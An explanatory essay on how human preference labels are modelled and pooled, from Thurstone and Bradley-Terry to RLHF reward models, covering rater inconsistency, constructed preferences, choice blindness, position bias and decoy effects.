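# Biases and Cultural Variation in Preference Judgements, and Whether Pooled Labels Recover the True Preference

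## Preference labels and the argument for pooling them

A preference judgement states which of two things a person thinks is better, or how good they think one thing is. Psychologists, food technologists and market researchers have collected such judgements for about a century. Since the late 2010s, developers of AI systems have also collected them to train language models to give answers that people like. The person who judges is a rater, and one recorded judgement is a label. A single label is weak evidence, because another rater, or the same rater on another day, may answer differently. Researchers and developers therefore usually pool labels, which means combining those of many raters into one result by averaging, voting or fitting a statistical model. The argument for pooling is that each rater is slightly wrong, but the errors go in different directions, so enough raters together reveal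 the true preference. This argument rests on several premises that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Comparisons and ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives two possible chatbot answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The short answer is one sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The long answer is a formatted plan with quick fixes for tonight, daily habits and the reason for each, a rule of thumb, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

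Raters commonly judge answers in one of two ways. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers side by side and says which is better. In a graded rating, the rater sees one answer and scores how good it is, say from 1 to 5. The formats overlap somewhat, since some comparison forms let the rater mark how much better the preferred answer is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone who trains a model on such data reduces it to a record of which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected, and keeps any ratings separately.

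Ratings and comparisons carry different information. A rater who gives the short answer 4 and the long answer 3 has implied a preference for the short one, and some developers derive comparisons from ratings this way. Ratings can't be recovered from comparisons, because a label that favours the short answer doesn't show whether the rater thought both answers excellent or both useless. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer may even be wrong, so long as the rejected one looked worse.

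### Latent values, from Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

Even a single rater who generally prefers the short answer will sometimes pick the long one. The standard explanation comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) took methods from experiments on lifted weights and shades of grey and applied them to things like handwriting and children's drawings. Thurstone supposed that an observer's impression of how good a specimen is fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The most common impression is the specimen's place on the scale, and the spread around it is wider for more ambiguous specimens. An observer who compares two specimens picks whichever seems better at that moment, so the judgements will be nearly unanimous if the specimens lie far apart on the scale and will vary from one comparison to the next if they lie close together.

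The proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen therefore measures its distance from the other. The simplest version of the law assumes that all spreads are equal and that the two impressions do not influence each other. The analyst converts the observed proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then multiplies by 1.414. A proportion of 73% corresponds to about 0.61 standard deviations, so the two specimens lie about 0.87 spreads apart.

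An item's place on the scale is a latent value, an unobserved number that a statistical model assigns to the item and uses to derive the labels. Thurstone wrote that the psychological scale is "at best an artificial construct", and he did not claim to have found such a value in anyone's mind.

*An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* by Thurstone describes the ideal case for the law of comparative judgement as a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Hardly anyone will compare two answers that many times, but Thurstone also offered a substitute, in which each member of a group judges each pair once and the spread across people replaces the spread across occasions. Thurstone considered this safe as long as the group isn't split between members prejudiced in favour of certain features of the items and members prejudiced against them. Most pooling of preference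 labels today makes the same substitution.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a close relative of Thurstone's model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, his interest came from sensory testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and where tasters judge more easily, and tire less, with few samples in front of them. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had in fact published the same model in the late 1920s, for rating chess players. If item A has latent value a and item B has latent value b, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater chooses A as

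P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose A, the short answer, has a latent value of 3 and B, the long one, has a latent value of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of labels will favour the short answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Values of 103 and 102 would predict the same labels as 3 and 2, because only the difference matters. An item with a high latent value is therefore better than the items it is compared with, but may still be bad.

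In practice, analysts use the formula to find the latent values that make the observed labels most probable. The model can then estimate preferences between answers that nobody compared, because it assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A difference of 1 in latent value corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the short answer beats the long one at those odds, and the long one beats a third answer at the same odds, the model implies that the short answer beats the third at about 7.4 to 1. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of one product with 372 comparisons, in which no taster compared the third variant with the fourth. The fitted values imply that the third would win about 62% of the time, an estimate based entirely on how each fared against the other two.

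The Bradley-Terry model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, and the choice rarely matters. Bradley cites tests on typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report the same of fitted models generally. They also collect more than a dozen derivations of the formula, including one that assumes only that odds multiply.

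### Noise, bias and disagreement

Suppose 100 raters each compare the two answers about sleep, and 73 choose the short one. The other 27 might have disagreed for any of three different reasons.

Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next without a consistent direction, as when a rater skims, gets distracted, or happens to be in the mood for detail. Bias is error with a consistent direction. If raters tend to favour whichever answer appears first on the screen, and the short answer always appears first, the labels will favour the short answer whatever the raters think of its content. Disagreement is a real difference in what raters prefer. If one rater wants a quick tip and another wants a plan, their labels may differ, but each correctly records that rater's preference.

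The count of 73 to 27 could come from 100 people who share a mild preference for the short answer and judge it noisily. It could also come from 100 people who do not care which answer they get but lean towards the first one on the screen. Or 73 people may firmly want the short answer and 27 may just as firmly want the long one. The Bradley-Terry model returns a difference in value of about 1 in every case, because it uses only the count. Many versions of the formula multiply this difference by a parameter, β, which represents how consistently raters pick the item with the higher value. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers usually fix β at one number, and that this treats every departure from the latent values as uniform random noise.

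Pooling can also conceal disagreement between judges. Bradley reprints an example from the 1952 work in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10, close to the 10 each expected if the judges had no preference. A chi-square test on the pooled counts is not significant (1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom), while a test that gives each judge separate latent values is just significant at the usual 5% level (9.58 on 4). With 15 comparisons per judge, this is weak evidence about the diets, but it illustrates how opposite tastes can add up to apparent indifference.

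To call noise and bias errors is to suppose that there is something for the label to get right. The usual name for it is the true preference, and the phrase has two senses:

- the preference that the rater held before anyone asked the question;
- the preference that the rater would hold if informed and reflective.

The preference a rater already holds can differ from the one they would reach after deliberation. A rater may have always liked short answers yet favour a long one after thinking about what helps people sleep. Writers on the subject sometimes mix these two senses. Horter and colleagues, for example, assume that people hold true preferences which bias obscures, but then take as their standard the choice a person might reach by deliberate reasoning. A latent value is different from both, since it is part of the statistical model and summarises the labels, whatever produced them.

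### How labels train a reward model

Developers of AI systems use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn labels into a training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already follow requests, have it write alternative answers, and collect comparisons from many raters. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number that serves as the latent value. Suppose it currently scores the short answer about sleep at 0.5 and the long one at 1.0. The formula then gives the short answer a 38% chance of winning. If the rater chose the short answer, the training step adjusts the reward model to raise that chance, which increases the short answer's score relative to the long one's. After many such steps, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen,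 and the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. They rely on labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer about sleep, and because, as Lambert observes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on the check instead. Some labels also come from other AI models, though the leading laboratories have not disclosed what proportion.

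The standard reward model does not take the labeller's identity as an input. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as a model of aggregate preferences from many crowdworkers. Training therefore pools their labels, and this pooling needs the same justification as any other.

### The argument in five premises

The argument is easiest to see with graded ratings. Let a thousand raters score the long answer, and write the score from rater i as

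xᵢ = vᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here vᵢ is the score that would correctly report rater i's preference, b is an error that all the raters share, and eᵢ is an error particular to this judgement. The average score is the average of the vᵢ, plus b, plus the average of the eᵢ. Adding raters shrinks only the last term. We need five premises to conclude that the average of many scores comes as close as we like to a single true value v.

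1. Each rater has a preference on the matter. Otherwise there is no vᵢ for the score to report. Lambert and colleagues trace this premise through philosophy and economics, and put at the head of their list of the field's assumptions that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured.

2. The label reports that preference with errors that have no common direction. In the equation, b is zero. Raters may be careless, so long as their carelessness favours long answers as often as short ones. The premise applies to either sense of "true preference", but it demands more in the second, where a widespread failure to reflect could itself push the labels in one direction.

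3. Raters read the question alike and want the same thing, so that every vᵢ is the same v. This is the condition that Thurstone attached to the use of groups. It has two parts, because raters with identical tastes can still answer different questions. Asked which answer about sleep is "better", one rater may think of her own bad nights and another of what would suit most people.

4. The raters' errors are independent: one rater's slip gives no information about the next rater's. Bradley relies on this when he multiplies the probabilities of all the separate judgements to find the best-fitting values. The premise differs from the second one. Imagine that each batch of raters gets its own instruction sheet, and that a badly worded sheet tilts a whole batch towards long answers or towards short ones, at random. Over many batches the errors have no common direction, yet within any one batch a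 thousand raters share a single mistake.

5. The pooling rule returns what the raters want. An average, a majority vote and a Bradley-Terry fit are different calculations, and they can disagree about the same labels. Say two raters give the short answer 4 and the long answer 3, while a third gives them 1 and 5. A majority vote picks the short answer by two to one. The averages are 3 for the short answer and about 3.7 for the long one, so averaging picks the long one. Whoever pools the labels has to choose a rule, and the argument goes through only if the chosen rule leads back to v.

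## Whether raters have a preference before they are asked

The first premise of the argument for pooling is that each rater has a preference, which the label records. A rater who has to choose between the short and the long answer about sleep will nearly always choose one, but can arrive at that choice in different ways. A rater who has disliked long answers for years has a stable preference, which existed before the question and will persist after it. A rater who has never thought about the matter may form a view while reading, perhaps because the instructions mention thoroughness. This is a constructed preference, and other instructions might have produced the opposite one. A rater who doesn't care and clicks an answer to reach the next screen has a non-attitude.

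Researchers can't tell from a single label whether a rater has a stable preference, constructed one when asked, or has none (a non-attitude). To find out, they have to ask again after a delay, reword the question without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the two answers. A rater with a stable preference should choose the same answer each time. A rater who constructs a preference may choose the same answer when the question is simply repeated, because the same cues are available, but should switch when new wording or a new order brings something else to mind. A rater with a non-attitude should switch at random, even when the question stays the same.

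Raters can give the same answer twice without having a preference. A rater who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer will also look consistent unless the repeat reverses the order of the answers.

### Answers that change between interviews

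The best-known evidence for non-attitudes comes from politics. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Each interview covered issues such as school desegregation, foreign aid, and the roles of government and private business in housing and utilities. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Party loyalty was far more stable, so these people were not careless about every question.

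Converse argued against the possibility that these respondents had changed their minds for good reasons. If opinions drift over time, the 1958 answers should predict the 1960 answers better than the 1956 answers do, but both predicted them equally well. He concluded that a hard core of people held fixed opinions on each issue and that everyone else answered at random. If that is literally true and random answers split evenly, then 13 in 20 people answering consistently implies that only 30% had an opinion. Those 6 in 20 are always consistent, and half of the other 14 are consistent by luck.

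Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Suppose that everyone has an opinion, but that the question is so vague that the same opinion sometimes leads to one answer and sometimes to another. Three waves of interviews are enough to see how an analyst can correct for this. Let ρ be the reliability of the question, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stability of people's opinions from the first wave to the second and from the second to the third. A standard model gives the correlations between the answers as

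r₁₂ = ρs₁₂,  r₂₃ = ρs₂₃,  r₁₃ = ρs₁₂s₂₃

and therefore ρ = r₁₂r₂₃/r₁₃. If all three correlations are 0.4, then ρ is 0.4 and both stabilities are 1. In other words, nobody's opinion has moved, and unreliability accounts for all the inconsistency. This is the same pattern of equal correlations that led Converse to infer random answering. After estimating the vagueness in Converse's study, Achen attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions and hardly any to the respondents.

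The correction does not settle the dispute, because ρ falls whenever answers fluctuate, whether the question is vague or the respondent has nothing to report. Zaller and Feldman (1992) accept that the fluctuation is almost all random, which they say panels of three and five waves strongly suggest, but they explain it differently. As Freeder and Turney summarise the theory, people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and sample from them when they answer. A voter might think of famine when one interviewer asks about foreign aid and of waste when the next one does. This voter has views to report but no single fixed position.

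*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, a recent paper from Harvard, revisits whether non-attitudes or flawed questions explain the instability. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, the researchers found both explanations inadequate. Their estimated flip rate of 23% is close to the result of a 1948 panel study in Elmira, where the range for changes in reported vote choice a month apart had a midpoint of 22%.

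Political surveys may exaggerate the problem for preference labels, since comparing two concrete things is easier than taking a position on foreign aid. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, tested whether people gave the same answer when a comparison was repeated. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled both the order of the facts and which patient appeared on the left. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

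Depending on the comparison, people went against their own usual choice in an average of 6% to 20% of answers. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so in about 35% of cases. That figure is below 50% because the usual choice is whichever side came up more often. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent on harder choices, where the facts were more divided. Most of these raters therefore had a fairly stable preference to report. Raters in general are probably less consistent than this sample, since more than 800 people passed the checks but did not complete three sessions.

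### Preferences that people form while answering

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people work out a preference when they need one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Part of the evidence is that people sometimes choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected.

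Constructed preferences can be so orderly that they are hard to detect. In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy each of several products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories, for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked the students the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the finer of two wines than for the ordinary one. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the differences between them made sense.

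A researcher who checked only whether each student's prices were consistent with one another would have found little wrong. If labels behave the same way, graded ratings are more vulnerable to anchoring than pairwise comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how highly the rater values the items overall. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2012 paper, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they re-examined this kind of anchoring with ordinary consumer goods.

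The economist Charles Plott proposed the main opposing view, the discovered-preference hypothesis, in 1996. He holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them, so early choices are impulsive and partly random and become consistent later. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory markets, where people trade for real money over many rounds. The first trades are often erratic, but prices then settle close to those economic theory predicts.

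In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler applied this idea to the finding that people often demand much more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. They trained their participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their decisions anonymous, and the gap disappeared. This suggests that some apparent instability in preferences comes from people misunderstanding the task. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later found that a gap remained for lottery tickets under similar procedures.

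Choices that settle down with practice do not necessarily reveal a preference that people already had. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed different groups different arbitrary prices, then had each small group bid repeatedly for the chance to earn money by listening to an unpleasant sound. Bids within each group converged, as Plott would expect, but the level depended on the price the group had seen first. The bidders may therefore have constructed their preferences rather than discovered them. To show discovery, an experiment would need to find that people who start from different anchors converge on the same level.

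Raters of AI answers get plenty of practice but little feedback of the kind Plott has in mind. A rater who prefers the long answer about sleep won't find out whether following it would have helped. The kidney experiment gives some idea of what practice does without feedback. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. Over the sessions, people with stable answers came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while many with unstable answers kept changing how much weight they gave each one. The people who simplified may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from their choices alone.

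If Plott is right, a rater's first answer can poorly reflect a preference the rater already has. The preference that emerges after practice is also closer to what the rater would prefer if informed and reflective than to anything the rater could have reported at the start.

### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson and colleagues tested how well people keep track of their own choices in an experiment published in 2005. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in some trials used a card trick to hand over the other face instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained, often in detail, why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

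In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers and clicked on the better one. After half of the pairs, another page showed one answer under a heading that said the rater had selected it, and asked the rater to justify the choice. Four times per rater, this page showed the answer the rater had rejected. Raters pointed out the switch in 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% went undetected.

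One rater had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Each swap happened after the rater had chosen, so it changed no labels, and 91% is not an error rate for labels. (Wu also trains reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, in a separate experiment.) The swaps test whether a rater recognises the chosen answer a moment later, without the alternative beside it or a letter to identify it. A rater might fail this test because they never had a preference, but they might also have had a slight preference and forgotten which text went with it, or noticed the mistake and not bothered to object.

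Wu's own data favour a mixture of these. Language models sorted the 200 justifications by which answer they described, and the results were then checked manually. Besides the 18 explicit objections, 69 justifications (34.5%) matched the answer that the rater had originally chosen, 42 (21%) matched the one on the page, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to place, such as "Good response. I like it". Only the 42 are clear cases of raters defending an answer they had not chosen. In the questionnaire afterwards, nine raters who had never objected during the task described the manipulation.

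People also miss swaps on questions where they very likely have a view. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral attitudes in which participants noticed only 33% to 50% of the reversals. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence about memory and how people explain themselves than about whether the original choice expressed a preference.

Wu notes that in follow-up work with faces, people who were misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices. This lends some support to the view that preferences are constructed when people are asked. If a false belief about a past choice can change the next one, a person's preference depends partly on what they think they preferred before. The more direct test of the original labels would be to show the same raters the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work. The raters agreed with the dataset's existing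 labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been close calls.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI answers

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which one rater had scored two very similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful it would be for a chatbot to fulfil a request. Both use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as inconsistent.

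In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 such pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper gives two conflicting figures. The main text reports 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), while an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%). The main text also puts the median PRISM rater's inconsistency rate at 56.4%, which is closer to the appendix figure. Inconsistency is common in these data, but its exact rate is unclear.

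Two similar items can deserve different scores, so the strictest test of a rater's consistency uses identical ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

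| Category | Cases | Example of an answer | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A non-committal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the rater's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

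They reasoned that no preference about a routine greeting could justify scores across the whole scale. But the same person could find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. A rater who gave a score of 47 to an answer that only repeats the question probably didn't read it.

The researchers selected only 44 cases, and chose them because the scores differed, so the cases show that such inconsistency happens but not what proportion of labels are non-attitudes. The sorting also depends on the researchers' own view of what a person could have a preference about. The coders classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no basis for a preference, but a rater might have had one. People in PRISM score several models' answers side by side, so a plain greeting could earn a low score next to a livelier one and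 a high score next to a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

PluriHarms allows a test of rewording, though it contains no exact repeats. The researchers chose three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

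The averages are more informative for pooling than these extreme cases. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters had a gap of more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual gaps went in both directions and cancelled out. For the reactor requests, 24% of raters had a gap that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording there moved raters in a common direction, so more raters would not have removed the difference. The two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, though, and the raters may have been responding to something real.

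### Whether consistent raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters affect which requests are judged harmful. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency and found that the more consistent half scored requests 13 points higher for harm on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. They then simulated panels of five raters, judging a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

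In this analysis, "inconsistency" refers to variation in a rater's scores across different requests on the same theme, not to different answers to the same question. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied, and a low ratio means that the rater treated requests on the same theme alike. Most raters averaged below 1, which is some evidence that their judgements had structure.

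A rater who scores everything near the maximum has little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by each rater's own variation partly corrects for this, because such a rater's scores will also vary little in the random sets. It doesn't correct for a rater who gives the maximum only on some themes. A strict rater might give 100 to all five requests about self-harm and low scores to harmless requests on other themes, which makes the ratio for self-harm zero. A more lenient rater might score the same five requests 40, 55, 70, 85 and 95, in order of seriousness, and give exactly the same scores the next day. The lenient rater's ratio is higher, although the scores are perfectly stable and draw finer distinctions. This could account for some of the link between consistency and severity, and having raters score the same requests twice would show how much.

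The figure of 18.6% should also be read with caution. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen of the 150 requests in PluriHarms would be about 11%, so the headline figure may combine the two counts. The researchers do not report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random, and with panels of five, some borderline verdicts would change anyway. Removing the raters with high ratios also mostly removes the lenient ones. If their leniency is a real opinion about harm, removing them replaces one group's preferences with another's rather than cleaning up the data. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

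### Inconsistency as a weak preference

Defenders of pooling can accept much of this evidence and still keep their argument. In a random-utility model such as Thurstone's, a rater who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a difference in latent value of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. The 25% of contexts in which the rater chooses the other answer help measure how weak that preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, and that training on them can be defensible.

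Raters with no preference do limited damage if they choose at random. Suppose 60% of raters choose A nine times out of ten, while the other 40% toss a coin. The pooled labels will favour A by 74% to 26%. The estimated difference in latent value will be about 1.0, compared with about 2.2 among the raters who have a preference, so the preference will look weaker than theirs, but A will still win. The first premise can therefore be relaxed to require only that some raters have a preference and that the rest do not lean either way.

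The weaker premise still has to hold, and the percentage alone cannot show that it does. Suppose a rater picks the short answer about sleep whenever the instructions mention clarity, and the long one whenever they mention completeness. The rater will choose the short answer 75% of the time if three quarters of the instruction sheets mention clarity, but 25% of the time if only a quarter do. In this case, the latent value depends as much on whoever wrote the instructions as on the rater.

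People with no preference may also tend to choose the same option. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

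## Biases in pairwise comparisons

The second premise of the argument for pooling is that errors have no common direction. This was false of the shoppers who favoured the right-most stockings, and asking a thousand more shoppers would have made the right-most pair seem even more certain to be the best. How far anyone can prevent such an error depends on the source of the bias. If the source is an item's position, moving the item exposes the bias. The source may also be the other options on offer, or a feature of the item itself, such as the length of an answer, which stays with the item wherever it appears.

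### Position

Nisbett and Wilson found the stockings effect by accident in 1977, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They asked 52 passers-by which of the four identical pairs was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that, from left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people, which works out to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position made no difference, a spread this uneven would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred such experiments.

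When the interviewers asked whether position might have influenced their choice, almost all the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have done so to avoid looking foolish. Either way, a researcher who relied on the shoppers' explanations would have missed the bias.

People do not always favour the right-hand side. Nakajima and colleagues mention that a repeat of the stockings experiment had mixed results, and that in another, with socks, the effect appeared only when shoppers were in a hurry. Nicholas Christenfeld found in 1995 that when a product filled three adjacent rows in American supermarkets, shoppers took 52% of the items from the middle row. Nakajima and colleagues made similar counts in Japanese supermarkets and found a modest bias towards the right. Where a product filled two rows, shoppers took 738 of the 1,358 items (54%) from the right-hand row.

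They suspect the explanation is often which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, which led people to pick items with a particular hand. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the left-most. A developer can't look up the size of the position bias and subtract it from a set of labels, because even its direction depends on the task.

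Randomising the order works whether raters favour the first answer or the second. Suppose the short answer about sleep has a latent value 0.2 higher than the long one, and whichever answer appears first gets a bonus of 0.5. If the short answer always appears first, the effective difference is 0.7 and raters choose it 67% of the time. If it always appears second, the difference is −0.3 and they choose it only 43% of the time, so most choices go to the worse answer. Randomising the order gives an average of 55%, which is also what the difference of 0.2 would give without position bias.

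The match is not quite exact (54.7% against 55.0%), and it gets worse as the bias grows. With a bonus of 3, raters would nearly always choose whichever answer came first, and the short answer would win only 51% of comparisons in a randomised order. The developer would then need about 27 times as many labels to tell its lead from a tie. Randomising also works only if both answers gain equally from coming first. If raters skim whatever they read second, a long answer may lose more by coming second than a short one does.

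Showing the same pair in both orders reveals how large the bias is. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) lists as an axiom of sound choice that the order of two options should not affect which one a person selects. If it doesn't, the chances of choosing the first-shown option in the two orders add up to 100%. With a bonus of 0.5 for the first-shown option, the chances are 67% and 57%, which add up to 124%.

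We can call the effect of answer position a bias without knowing what the raters want, because hardly anyone prefers an answer for being on the left. If a rater's choice changes when the answers swap places, it contains an error under either meaning of "true preference".

### The other options

Position effects do not change the latent values of the items, but other experiments suggest that how much people value an item can depend on what else is available. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced the best-known case, the attraction effect. People choosing between two options are offered a third, called a decoy, which is clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. Few people choose the decoy, but adding it makes more people choose the option that is clearly better than it.

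Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, produced the attraction effect with gambles. When people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, 14% took the riskier gamble. Another group was also offered a decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507, which has both a lower probability and a smaller prize than the riskier gamble. In this group, 28% took the riskier gamble.

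A fixed latent value cannot produce this result. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options is

P(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c))

A new option then takes choices from A and B in proportion to their shares, so the odds between A and B stay the same. In the experiment, the risky gamble's 14% share puts it 1.8 below the safe one in latent value. With the decoy present, the safe gamble's share was at most 72%, so the gap had shrunk to 0.9 or less. Thurstone's fluctuating values can't explain this either. Anyone who picks the risky gamble as the best of three at some moment would also have picked it as the best of two, so an extra option could only lower its share.

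The similarity effect is less damaging to the idea that people have stable preferences. A new option tends to take choices mainly from whatever it resembles. Suppose raters split evenly between the short answer about sleep and the long plan, and the developer adds a second, nearly identical plan. The formula predicts a third of the choices for each. More plausibly, the raters who want a plan divide between the two plans, and the short answer keeps its half. Every rater can have a fixed preference here, and the mistake is to describe all of them with one set of latent values.

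The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is people's tendency to choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. A shopper choosing between a basic camera and a better one may lean towards the better one once a very expensive model is added. Fixed preferences do not easily explain this, because the expensive camera would have to take its buyers mostly from the basic camera, which it resembles least.

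Frederick and colleagues doubt that the attraction effect matters much outside the laboratory, because most demonstrations describe every option entirely in numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one quality without numbers, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one, people sampled cherry and grape drinks, and adding a half-strength grape drink cut the ordinary grape drink's share from 53% to 39%. They then varied only the display, replacing a gamble's percentage chance of winning with the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's numerical score for picture quality with a photograph.

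| Choice | Display | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, $197 or $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, $197 or $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, $12 or $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, $12 or $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Quality score | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The table also shows a distortion besides the decoy effect. Even without a decoy, the share choosing the riskier gamble rose from 14% to 24%, and from 21% to 34%, when a wheel replaced the number.

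Numbers might matter partly because they let people compare rates of exchange. Frederick and colleagues, following Simonson and Amos Tversky, illustrate this with three cars that do 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000. The second car looks like a bargain beside the third, but only to someone who can calculate these rates. A buyer who judges picture quality by looking at a screen can't do so, because they have no number for quality.

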